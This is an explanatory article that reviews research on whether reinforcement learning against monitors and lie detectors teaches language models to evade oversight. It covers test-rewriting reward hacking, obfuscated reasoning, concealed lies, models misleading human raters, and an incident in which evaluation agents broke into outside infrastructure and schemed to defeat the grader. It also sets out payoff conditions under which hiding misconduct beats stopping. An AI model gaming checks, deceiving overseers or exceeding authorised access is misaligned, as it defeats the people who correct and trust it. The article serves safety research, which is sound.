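# Does training against an adaptive adversarial overseer teach models to evade oversight?

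## Policies, overseers and what counts as evasion

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. The model produces outputs, which a program, a person or another model scores. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the scorer makes mistakes, the model may learn to produce outputs that score well but aren't what the developers wanted.

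Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, created a small example of this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on medium and hard programming problems, with a reward of 3.0 points for code that passed the unit tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. An answer could redefine the function that runs the tests so that they passed whatever the rest of the code did. Without a monitor, the model learned to do this in every run, although nobody prompted it to. The researchers then added a monitor and subtracted points whenever it flagged an answer. The monitor was either a much larger language model that read the answer or a small classifier that read Qwen's internal activity. In most of these runs, the model still ended up redefining the function.

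That result may have been bad luck with two weak monitors, or it may be what such penalties generally teach. It is also unclear whether repeatedly retraining the monitor on whatever slipped past it would have made the result better or worse. The behaviour is not confined to small models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one test suite.

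### The training loop

The *policy* is the model being trained, which acts as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The *overseer* is whatever judges those outputs during training. *Misconduct* is any output the overseer is meant to catch, such as a lie or a wrong solution presented as right. The test rewriting described above is a kind of misconduct that researchers call *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task.

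One turn of the loop goes like this. The policy receives a prompt and writes an output. The overseer returns a number, the reward. The algorithm then nudges the policy's weights and the loop starts again, often thousands of times. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes the nudge as

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ with output $y$, and $\Psi$ for how good that output was. A positive $\Psi$ makes the output more likely, a negative one less likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, $\Psi$ comes from comparing an output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt; Wong and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 16 prompts at every step. In the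 usual arrangement this number is all that reaches the policy. It carries no reason for the verdict, so an answer that scored well because it was honest and an answer that scored well because it got through push the weights in the same way.

Training is *on-policy* when the scored outputs are freshly generated by the current policy, and *off-policy* when they come from somewhere else, such as a fixed file of good and bad answers. On-policy training lets the policy discover ways to evade the overseer that nobody put in the data. If one answer in a thousand gets past the overseer, the policy can find it by chance, earn reward for it and produce more of it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained policies both ways with a lie detector helping to label the data, and the widespread undetected lying came from the on-policy runs.

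A common restraint is the *KL penalty*, a cost that grows as the policy's outputs move away from those of a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The reason, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy which maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. With the penalty, the algorithm maximises

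$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

and $\beta$ sets how tight the leash is. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the policy that solves this exactly: take each output's probability under the reference model, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale. An output that earns one point more than a rival therefore gains on it by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Suppose the reference model told one particular lie for every thousand truths, and the lie pays a point more. Under the strong penalty it stays rare. Under the weak one it takes over. Many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents drop the penalty altogether, Lambert adds, among them those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3.

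### What an overseer reads, and how often it is right

An overseer may read only the final output, or it may also read the *chain of thought*, the working that a reasoning model writes out before its answer. Instead of reading the text, it may use an *activation probe*, a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a model as it processes text to predict some property, such as whether the text is a lie. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector was a logistic regression probe on the activity of a middle layer at the last token of the response. They fitted it to the 5% of their examples set aside with true labels.

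To evaluate an overseer, researchers need *ground truth*, a reliable label of whether an output is correct or honest that does not depend on the overseer's verdict. Real training uses an overseer because such labels are scarce or expensive, so experiments use tasks where an exact check exists. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an experiment in which a policy trains for 150 steps against a flawed verifier while an exact verifier separately scores every output.

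Given ground truth, one can compute the overseer's *detection rate*, the share of misconduct it flags, and its *false positive rate*, the share of acceptable outputs it wrongly flags. Most overseers return a score, and the choice of threshold trades one rate against the other. Cundy and Gleave raised their lie detector's detection rate from about 35% to 99.8% by letting its false positive rate rise from 0 to 25%. Wong and colleagues set their probe's threshold to give a false positive rate of 5%. The *undetected misconduct rate*, the share of all outputs that are unflagged misconduct, equals the misconduct rate times one minus the detection rate. All of these rates are specific to a policy, so a detection rate measured before training may no longer hold once training changes the policy's outputs.

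### Two questions about an overseer

For evasion, the most important differences between overseers are whether they change while the policy trains and, if so, what their own training rewards. A *fixed overseer* does not change. A *retrained overseer* is updated on the policy's newer outputs, in rounds or continuously. It is *cooperative* if it is trained to give feedback that improves the policy's work, and *adversarially adapting* if it is trained to catch what the policy currently gets past it.

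| Overseer | Changes during training? | What its own training rewards | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Usually not | Predicting which of two answers people prefer | Fixed |
| Lie detector | Usually not | Telling known lies from known truths | Fixed |
| Co-trained critic | Yes | Comments that lead to a better next attempt | Cooperative |
| Verifier facing provers | Yes, each round | Telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, including ones written to fool it | Adversarially adapting |
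| Debater | Yes | Winning a judge over against the rival's answer | Adversarially adapting; the judge may stay fixed |
| Red team | Yes | Inputs that make the policy fail | Adversarially adapting, on the input side |

The last three rows need some care. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, to judge them. Each round first trained the verifier on solutions from earlier provers, using the known answers as labels, and then trained the prover, which was told at random to be helpful or sneaky. Both roles earned reward for convincing solutions, but the helpful prover's had to be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect. The verifier is therefore an opponent to the sneaky prover and something close to a partner to the helpful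 one. The sneaky prover also differs from the coding model at the start because its designers deliberately rewarded it for deception. Debate is a similar method, except that the judge sees both sides at once.

Red teaming reverses this arrangement. OpenAI trained *GPT‑Red* (2026), an attacking model, at the same time as a collection of defenders. The attacker earned reward for causing a valid failure, such as getting a defender to obey a malicious instruction planted in a web page or file, and the defenders earned reward for resisting and still finishing their task. Each training environment, not the attacker, specifies what counts as a successful attack, so a defender gains nothing by looking innocent to the attacker.

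Many real systems fall between these classes. For example, a reward model that developers update every few weeks with new human comparisons is a retrained overseer, but the updates don't specifically target the policy's latest exploits. To target those, developers need ground truth from a source other than the overseer to identify what it missed. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

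### Four outcomes behind one low score

An overseer with a 5% false positive rate flags 50 of a thousand outputs from an entirely honest policy. If another policy cheats in 900 of its thousand outputs, in a way the overseer catches only 5% of the time, the overseer flags 45 cheating outputs and 5 honest ones. That is also 50, so the two policies look the same from inside the training loop.

Zhou and Tao (2026) produced this situation in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems in which it could pass the one visible test by hard-coding the expected result, and penalised it with monitors that measure how early in its reasoning it commits to its final answer. All six runs with these monitors ended with a median monitor score of zero. But the share of outputs that passed the visible test and failed hidden tests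 ranged from 9% to 94%, and runs that differed only in their random seed produced both extremes.

A low score can mean that the policy has stopped misbehaving, which is the desired outcome, but a policy that does less of everything can also get a low score. In some of Wong and colleagues' runs under heavy penalties, the model ended up returning only incorrect answers, which they count as another way of hacking the monitor.

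Alternatively, the policy may have shifted toward outputs that the overseer already misjudged, without the overseer getting worse at anything. Only some of the overseer's errors are useful to the policy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* finds that policies exploit a verifier's optimism about behaviour they can reach. In that experiment, an explanation from late in training cited eight features of a decision when only three determined it, which made the cited set trivially sufficient.

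The policy may also have changed so that misconduct the overseer would once have caught now passes. Wong and colleagues could distinguish this from exploitation of the probe's existing errors by running the probe on both the original model's activations and the trained model's. In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first exploited mistakes the probe already made, and its internal representations shifted away from the probe only later, when reward hacking was already dominant. A change in the policy is called *obfuscation* when it affects the reasoning, explanation or internal activity that used to reveal the misconduct. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports models that hacked at least 59% of the time on coding tasks while their chains of thought either sounded compliant or shrank to uninformative phrases.

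Both the drift onto old errors and the change in the policy count as *evasion*, a learned change that lowers the chance of detection while the misconduct continues. Either may work only against the overseer used in training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, describes the usual test, in which a panel of other verifiers, none of them used in training, also scores the policy. If the policy has merely learned to please the verifier it trained against, the panel will mark it down. *General evasion*, the outcome that worries people most, would get past the panel too, or work on tasks absent from training. The coding case hints at it. The judge that Wong and colleagues trained against lost 43% of its accuracy in the runs they checked, and three judges not used in training lost between 30% and 34%. This could be a transferable skill or, equally, a weakness that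 all four judges share, and Wong and colleagues leave both readings open.

None of this requires the policy to intend anything. The update rule strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of why. Rogero recalls a simulated claw that learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that a human rater believed it had grasped the ball. A simple algorithm had found the pose more or less by accident, and the reward reinforced it. Zhou and Tao's policies never received the monitor's score or identity as input, and Wong and colleagues' model wrote no chain of thought in which to plan. Newer models do sometimes reason openly about fooling a grader, so intent, or something that reads like it, can be present. The four outcomes are defined by what happens to misconduct and detection, so they apply with or without intent.

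### Three predictions about a moving overseer

With an overseer that keeps learning to catch the policy, expectations diverge.

The hopeful prediction is that retraining the overseer closes gaps until honesty is the easiest way left to earn reward, because each trick works only until the next update. Kirchner and colleagues found some evidence for this. Over successive rounds of training, their verifiers became harder to fool, including by attacks unlike those in training, and the helpful prover solved more problems. They also prove that in an idealised version of the game, where the verifier moves first, the players are at equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover is always right and always believed, and no prover can fool the verifier. Real networks are not guaranteed to reach that equilibrium.

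The opposing prediction is that the policy will cycle endlessly through narrow tricks. Retraining the overseer on the newest trick may reopen an older gap, which the policy then exploits again. The worry comes from *self-play*, training in which two models, or two roles of one model, learn by competing with each other. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play assumes a model that beats the latest opponent also beats the earlier ones, which is false in games like rock-paper-scissors. A policy in such a cycle would never become honest, but it would not get better at evading overseers in general either.

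The most pessimistic prediction is that a changing overseer selects for a general skill at evasion. If narrow tricks keep ceasing to work, the strategies that survive will be those that work against many overseers, including ones nobody has built yet. For example, if developers refit a probe every hundred steps, a policy can keep beating it only if no such probe can read the policy's internals. The clearest demonstration of this mechanism comes from Core War, a game that involves no oversight, in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for the game. A program evolved against a single opponent typically beat only about 28% of a set of human-written programs. When each new program had to face all its predecessors, the programs became more and more general, and separate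 runs converged on similar behaviour.

Keeping old opponents in play is also the standard protection against cycling, which is awkward because the same measure could breed a general skill. The analogy with Core War is imperfect, since a Core War program cannot win by declining to fight, whereas a policy can always stop the misconduct. Whether training leads it to stop depends on how each course is rewarded. Kirchner and colleagues' experiment shows how close the hopeful and bleak predictions can be. As their verifiers became harder to fool, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and human judges caught fewer of them.

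## When hiding misconduct pays more than stopping it

Whether training pushes a policy to stop misbehaving depends on how much reward stopping brings compared with the alternatives. This comparison takes a few lines of algebra, but it predicts real training runs only roughly, mainly because overseers make systematic mistakes and policies don't try every possible behavior.

### Honest work, open misconduct and concealed misconduct

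Suppose honest work on a task succeeds with probability $p$, and success pays $R$. Misconduct always looks like success and pays $G$, but whenever the overseer flags it the policy loses $L$, which includes both the forfeited reward and any fine on top. The overseer flags open misconduct at rate $d$. Concealment lowers that rate to $d_h$ and costs the policy $c$. On average the three options earn

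$$\text{honest: } pR, \qquad \text{open: } G - dL, \qquad \text{concealed: } G - d_hL - c$$

and concealment is the best of them when

$$(d - d_h)L > c \quad \text{and} \quad G - d_hL - c > pR.$$

In words, hiding must cost less than the penalty it avoids, and hidden misconduct must still earn more than honest work.

Let $R = G = 1$, and let a flag cancel the reward, so $L = 1$ too. The overseer flags 90% of open misconduct and 20% of concealed misconduct, and concealment reduces the reward by 0.1. Without the overseer, open misconduct earns 1 and beats honest work on every task the policy sometimes fails. With the overseer, open misconduct earns 0.1 and concealed misconduct earns 0.7. The policy now does best by working honestly on tasks it solves more than 70% of the time and concealing misconduct on the rest. If it could not conceal misconduct, honest work would earn more on any task it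 solves more than 10% of the time.

The cost $c$ may be very small for a language model. A person spends their own time covering their tracks, but Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that concealment need not cost an AI agent anything when it uses the provider's resources. Developers have to build a cost into the reward. A KL penalty does this to some extent, because it lowers the reward for wording that the reference model would rarely produce.

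Catching more open misconduct doesn't necessarily help either. It makes open misconduct less profitable, but it also widens the gap between $d$ and $d_h$, which increases the reward for hiding. The economists Gans and Holden prove a general version of this in a model of audits. Stronger auditing deters some agents, but those that continue hide their violations better, and the auditor can end up catching a smaller share of them. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a related trade-off, in which the highest-scoring cheats were often the easiest to detect.

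### Why catching a third of lies isn't enough

Cundy and Gleave used a simple version of these payoffs in their lie-detector experiment: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. If the detector catches lies at rate $d$, a lie earns on average

$$2(1-d) - d = 2 - 3d.$$

Telling the truth earns 1 point, so lying earns less on average once the detection rate $d$ rises above 1/3. If a detector catches half of all lies, the average lie earns half a point. By this calculation, even a mediocre detector should produce an honest policy, yet Cundy and Gleave's policies could still end up lying at detection rates near 70%.

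The calculation assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught. Suppose instead that there are ten kinds of lie, and the detector always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. If a policy uses all ten equally, the detector catches 90% of its lies, and the average lie gets a reward of −0.7. But a lie of the tenth kind gets a reward of 2, twice as much as the truth. Once the policy tells only that kind, the same detector catches nothing. Honesty is the best option only if the detector catches more than a third of *each* kind of lie that the policy can find, and an average detection rate measured before training can't establish that.

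This is why random errors do much less damage than systematic ones. Wong and colleagues found that their real monitors did worse than less accurate simulated ones whose errors were uncorrelated. The most extreme systematic error is never seeing some part of the policy's behaviour. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), agents could take actions hidden from the people rating them, and reinforcement learning for task success drove the deception rate to nearly 100% on every task.

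Raising the penalty helps only up to a point, because overseers also flag honest work. If they do so at rate $f$, honest work earns $pR - fL$, and each extra point of penalty changes its advantage over concealed misconduct by $d_h - f$. So once the overseer flags honest work more often than it flags concealed misconduct, a heavier penalty makes concealment more attractive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds a similar upper limit in a model of selection among AI systems. Compliant systems in that model still receive mistaken penalties, whereas systems that only appear aligned, or that escape evaluation, avoid penalties altogether. For one choice of parameters, compliance won only when the penalty was between about 0.123 and 0.556.

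### Tasks the policy cannot solve

A real policy meets both easy and hard tasks in one training run, so $p$ varies. Hochberg (2026) builds a mathematical model of reinforcement learning around this variation in *Fixed or just hidden?*. When developers discover misbehaviour, they respond with what Hochberg calls a patch, a training penalty for each instance that a monitor detects. Hochberg treats a patch as a selection pressure, an idea from evolutionary theory. If the monitor misses some of the misbehaviour, training may favour the hidden kinds. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar comparison with camouflage, which helps prey survive whether or not they know they are hiding.

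Hochberg finds that the penalty can restore honest effort on tasks where the policy has high confidence of success. On tasks where it lacks that confidence, the penalty replaces open cheating with concealed cheating whenever the two conditions given earlier hold. On unsolvable tasks, if cheating and hiding it both take little effort, only near-certain detection deters concealment.

The result for unsolvable tasks is easy to reproduce if a flag only cancels a reward of 1. Honest work then earns nothing and concealed misconduct earns $1 - d_h - c$. With $c$ at 0.05, the overseer would have to flag more than 95% of concealed misconduct to make it unprofitable. If a flag subtracted 10 points instead of 1, that threshold would fall to 9.5%.

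Gans and Holden show that even rare random audits can deter every type of agent, as long as developers can make the penalty as large as they need, evidence of the violation survives concealment, and the agent can't learn beforehand whether an audit is coming. But if an agent gains more from the violation than it loses by erasing the evidence, no penalty or audit rate will deter every type, because audits would find nothing and the penalty would never apply.

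*HACKTRACE* (2026) includes a case where the penalty was too small. Its policy wrote code under a penalty from one of two probes. At a low penalty weight, a cheating answer that passed the visible tests still earned a reward of 0.56 or 0.66, depending on the probe, while a failing answer earned about −0.08. Cheating therefore remained the best option on problems whose visible tests no honest solution could pass. In other runs with a penalty weight of 10, the policy cheated only 0.3% of the time under one probe and 1.2% under the other.

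Gans and Holden see the same incentives in a real incident. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by an OpenAI model. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer, and the worst penalty the agents anticipated was disqualification, so an unauthorised attempt could never leave them worse off than stopping. The grader did not check how the agents had obtained their answers, but many agents that already had the answers expected such a check and kept attacking other systems to look for ways to defeat it.

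### Two alternatives to a penalty

Hochberg identifies two alternatives that do not always select for concealment. One is to withdraw the reward for cheating, which sets $G$ to zero, so hiding misconduct no longer protects any reward. Developers can do this by repairing the task, for example by preventing an answer from redefining the function that tests it. Cancelling the reward whenever a monitor fires does not have the same effect, because misconduct that the monitor misses is still rewarded with $G$.

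Removing flagged outputs from the training data is even weaker, because a discarded output doesn't change the weights. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tried this with an arithmetic game in which the policy was told not to read a certain file. Removing the outputs that broke the rule did not reliably prevent reward hacking.

The other option is to reward an honest report that a task has no solution. Concealed misconduct is then the best choice only if it earns more than both that reward and $pR$. In the numerical example it earned 0.7, so a reward of 0.75 would make reporting the better choice on an unsolvable task. But 0.75 is more than the policy earns from honest work on a task it solves 60% of the time. Unless someone can check that the task is unsolvable, the policy may learn to report failure on tasks it could often have solved.

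Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) produced this failure on grade-school maths in *Honesty Is a Race*. Before reinforcement learning, their small model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. They then trained it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. In two runs where the penalty was too heavy, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems and saying "I don't know" to many it could probably have solved. Mixing in tasks with known solutions would let developers penalise some of these false reports, but only on those tasks.

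Work on this second alternative is at an early stage. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a proof of concept that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) evaluated coding agents that ran into defective tests. Giving them both a channel for reporting the defect and a policy against reward hacking significantly reduced the hacking.

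### When the overseer moves

Retraining the overseer changes the detection rates but not the rewards. How much this helps depends on what the overseer retains from earlier rounds. A toy game can illustrate this, though its numbers don't describe any real training run.

The policy can cheat in two ways, A and B, and the overseer can check for only one of them in each round. Honest work scores 0. Cheating scores −1 if the overseer checks for the method used and +1 if it checks for the other.

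If the overseer always checks for the style the policy used in the previous round, a policy that alternates between styles A and B gains a point every round, even though the overseer keeps updating. If the overseer instead tosses a coin to choose which style to check for, each style gets through half the time and cheating averages 0 points. Honest work also scores 0, so the reward still doesn't favour honesty. If the overseer is no longer limited to one check per round, and it remembers both styles and looks for both, cheating in either style loses a point and honest work is the best option.

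Random checking becomes less effective as the number of styles grows. With four styles and one check per round, cheating goes undetected three times in four and earns half a point on average. Random checking also works only if the policy can't tell which check is coming. Gans and Holden show that when an agent can pay to find out, audits need a minimum frequency that no increase in the penalty can reduce. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) similarly worries that an agent that can distinguish alignment training from ordinary task training may learn to respect safety rules only during alignment training.

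An overseer that remembers every old style is still vulnerable to a new one, because it can learn about style C only after the policy has used it and ground truth has exposed it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that discovers and updates its penalties while the policy trains. The system suppresses hacks only after they appear in the policy's outputs.

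Baum expects this contest to go badly, arguing that a better monitor helps but leaves the incentive to hide misconduct in place, and that more training can make an agent better at evading the monitor and therefore less safe. In the toy game, more training has this effect only while the policy can still find new styles. If it runs out, the overseer with full memory wins. We can't determine from the algebra how many styles a language model can find.

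### Behaviour the policy never samples

An option has no effect on training until the policy tries it, however well it would pay. GRPO compares several outputs for the same prompt, so a group of outputs that all tell the truth and all earn the same reward produces no push, even if a lie would have earned twice as much. Bottman and Oblomkov derive the size of the push for a choice between two verdicts. If the policy gives one of them with probability $h$, and each group holds $n$ outputs, the expected push toward that verdict is

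$$(n-1)\,h(1-h)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more it earns than the other on average. The factor $h(1-h)$ is 0.25 when the two verdicts are equally common and about 0.001 when one of them turns up once in a thousand outputs. Incentive and exploration multiply, so a large $\Delta$ does very little while the behaviour is rare.

Wong and colleagues sampled 256 outputs at each step. If a form of misconduct has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each output, it has about a 23% chance of appearing in any given step, and the policy will soon produce it. If the chance per output is one in a million, it would appear about once in 3,900 steps. A policy may therefore stay honest under an overseer that it could profitably evade, simply because it never sampled the evasion. Longer training makes that honesty less secure because the policy has more chances to sample it.

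Honest behaviour can disappear in the same way. In Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments, a model chose between a claim that was rewarded without being checked, such as "this program is correct", and a claim that needed evidence, such as an input that exposes a bug. When the program did have a bug, calling it correct was a bluff that always earned $b$. An honest attempt earned $r$ with probability $p$, so bluffing had the higher expected reward when $b > pr$. This is the earlier inequality for the case where the overseer never flags the misconduct and hiding it does not reduce the reward. Across seven conditions, including the maths problems above, no run with $pr > b$ ended with honesty at 20% or less, the threshold for collapse.

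Just below that line, the outcome depended on whether the model got better at producing valid evidence before its honest attempts became too rare. In a logic task with $pr$ at 95% of $b$, the model improved in time. All four runs drifted toward bluffing and then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. Bottman and Oblomkov compared this with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Better evidence did not increase the reward under the lottery, and all four runs collapsed into bluffing. With $pr$ further below $b$, honest attempts died out before the model could improve, and the collapse looked permanent.

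They therefore suggest rewarding honest attempts generously at first and reducing the reward once the model's success rate has risen. On a harder version of the logic task, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When the same model was trained with the lower reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, then partly recovered, to at most 47%. The initial reward can also be too high. When $pr$ was three times $b$, two coding models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

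## Fixed overseers in preference training

Most chat models learn partly from people's preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. They then train the chat model to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model usually stays fixed during this training, so a kind of error that raters overlooked can keep earning reward until training ends.

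### What human raters miss

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this kind of training affects people's ability to spot wrong answers. They used two tasks with known solutions. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for its problem, 34 on average.

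The training reward was cruder. For the passages, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For the programs, the policy earned reward by passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked code with two or three simple tests they wrote themselves.

Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. They approved more of the outputs from after training, although these were correct hardly more often, and they caught far fewer of the wrong ones.

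| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs caught, before training | Wrong outputs caught, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Wen and colleagues report the share of wrong outputs that people approved, which they call the false positive rate. After training, it rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. They calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, since people spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training and wrote slightly more tests for them.

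As a control, the researchers repeated the training with an oracle reward, given only for correct answers. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than with the ordinary reward. This suggests that flaws in the ordinary reward, rather than the training algorithm, caused the problem.

Later work has weakened the result on passages. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the passage. The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it, so training could teach the policy little except how to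 sound convincing.

They then repaired the setup that used the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, switching to Llama 3.1, which can fit it, and letting the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompt, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, though, so the cuts alone don't explain the original pattern.

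Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters often can't check a long source. That is true of some oversight, but the original paper doesn't mention it. The passage results are better read as a study of a judge who can't check the answer than of ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the coding model, for which the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. They suspect that a tight limit on program length pushed the policy toward dense code that people find hard to read. The programming result is the stronger of the two, but it comes from ten raters and one small model.

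### Giving the raters a lie detector

A detector that flags responses for closer checking might help raters catch lies they would otherwise overlook. Cundy and Gleave, whose detector and payoffs were described earlier, tested this on DolusChat, 65,000 conversations they generated with frontier language models. In each conversation, an AI assistant receives several facts, including at least one it might have a motive to hide, and a question that touches on that fact. The dataset includes a truthful and a deceptive answer to each question. In one example, a faulty filter has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the deceptive one denies that there was an incident.

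The researchers fitted the detector to 5% of the conversations, kept another 5% for evaluation and used the remaining 58,500 for preference training. They simulated two raters. An inexpensive one preferred lies, as if fooled by them, and an expensive one preferred the truth but stepped in only when the detector flagged an answer. A formula then chose the preferred answer in each pair at random, with

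$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

where $R_{\text{truth}}$ is 1 and $R_{\text{lie}}$ is 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a flagged one. An undetected lie therefore beat the truth in about 73% of comparisons. Cundy and Gleave put the figure for a flagged lie at 5%, but the formula gives 12%, which is also the value in a larger follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*.

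The detector had no further part in training. The policy first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then trained on the preferences in one of two ways. With GRPO, the policy wrote eight new answers to each prompt, and a reward model fitted to the labels scored them. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), an off-policy method, made the preferred answer in each stored pair more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model or new answers from the policy.

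GRPO therefore trained the policy against a fixed reward model rather than the detector itself. The reward model had learned what the raters favoured, including the lies that the detector tended to miss.

### Why GRPO and DPO diverged

Cundy and Gleave ran most of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Under GRPO, the policy deceived in more than 85% of its answers once the detection rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%, and the detector used for labelling missed nearly all of those lies. At a 95% detection rate, the policy deceived in only 8% of its answers. DPO policies deceived in less than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, and their deception rose gradually as the detector got worse.

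Both algorithms used the same prompts and labels, so Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. If a GRPO policy answers one prompt twice with the same lie in different words and only one answer scores well, the update makes that answer's wording more likely. DPO trains on one truthful and one deceptive answer per prompt, both written in advance by other models. It can learn how often raters prefer lies, but a single pair gives it little information about which features of a lie made it pass.

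The labels show how much this search contributed. At a detection rate of 57%, the formula favours the lie in about 38% of pairs, so a policy that copied the raters' preferences would lie about that often. The GRPO policy trained at that rate lied in 93% of its answers. It had shifted to lies that the detector missed, like the tenth kind of lie in the earlier example. At a detection rate of 82%, the formula favours the lie in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO policy trained at that rate lied in 15% of its answers.

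The DPO result is less reassuring than it looks. Llama already deceived in about 22% of its answers before this training, so a rate just under 25% means that DPO left honesty roughly unchanged. When the detection rate was near 90%, DPO policies did deceive in less than 10% of answers. Cundy and Gleave also note that DPO generally performs worse than on-policy methods, though usually by less than it did here, so a developer who chose it for safety would probably give up some capability. The follow-up leaves out DPO because its limited exploration makes it a weak stress test, so the larger experiments don't retest the comparison between DPO and on-policy methods.

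Cundy and Gleave trained a better reward model directly on the payoffs instead of on noisy comparisons. With it, GRPO policies needed a more sensitive detector before they became honest. This reward model could more easily learn which lies went unflagged. As the detection rate rises, though, the data contain fewer undetected lies to learn from. At a detection rate of 88%, the reward model identified about 35% of undetected lies as undetected, and near 100% it identified almost none. So some of the honesty at high detection rates comes from the reward model's failure to learn which lies the raters miss. Cundy and Gleave warn that larger models, which learn from fewer examples, may not fail in the same way.

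### The KL penalty and the reference model

At a detection rate of about 70%, the deception rate under GRPO depended on the strength of the KL penalty. When the coefficient $\beta$ was below 0.05, about 90% of the policy's answers were undetected lies. As $\beta$ increased, the deception rate fell toward zero, consistent with the earlier formula, in which a strong penalty keeps rare lies rare. At a detection rate of about 91%, $\beta$ had much less effect, and it made no significant difference to DPO.

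With a very weak penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), every answer followed the same template, which a developer would notice after reading a few. At the default of 0.1, the answers were much more varied and fluent, including those from policies that lied most of the time.

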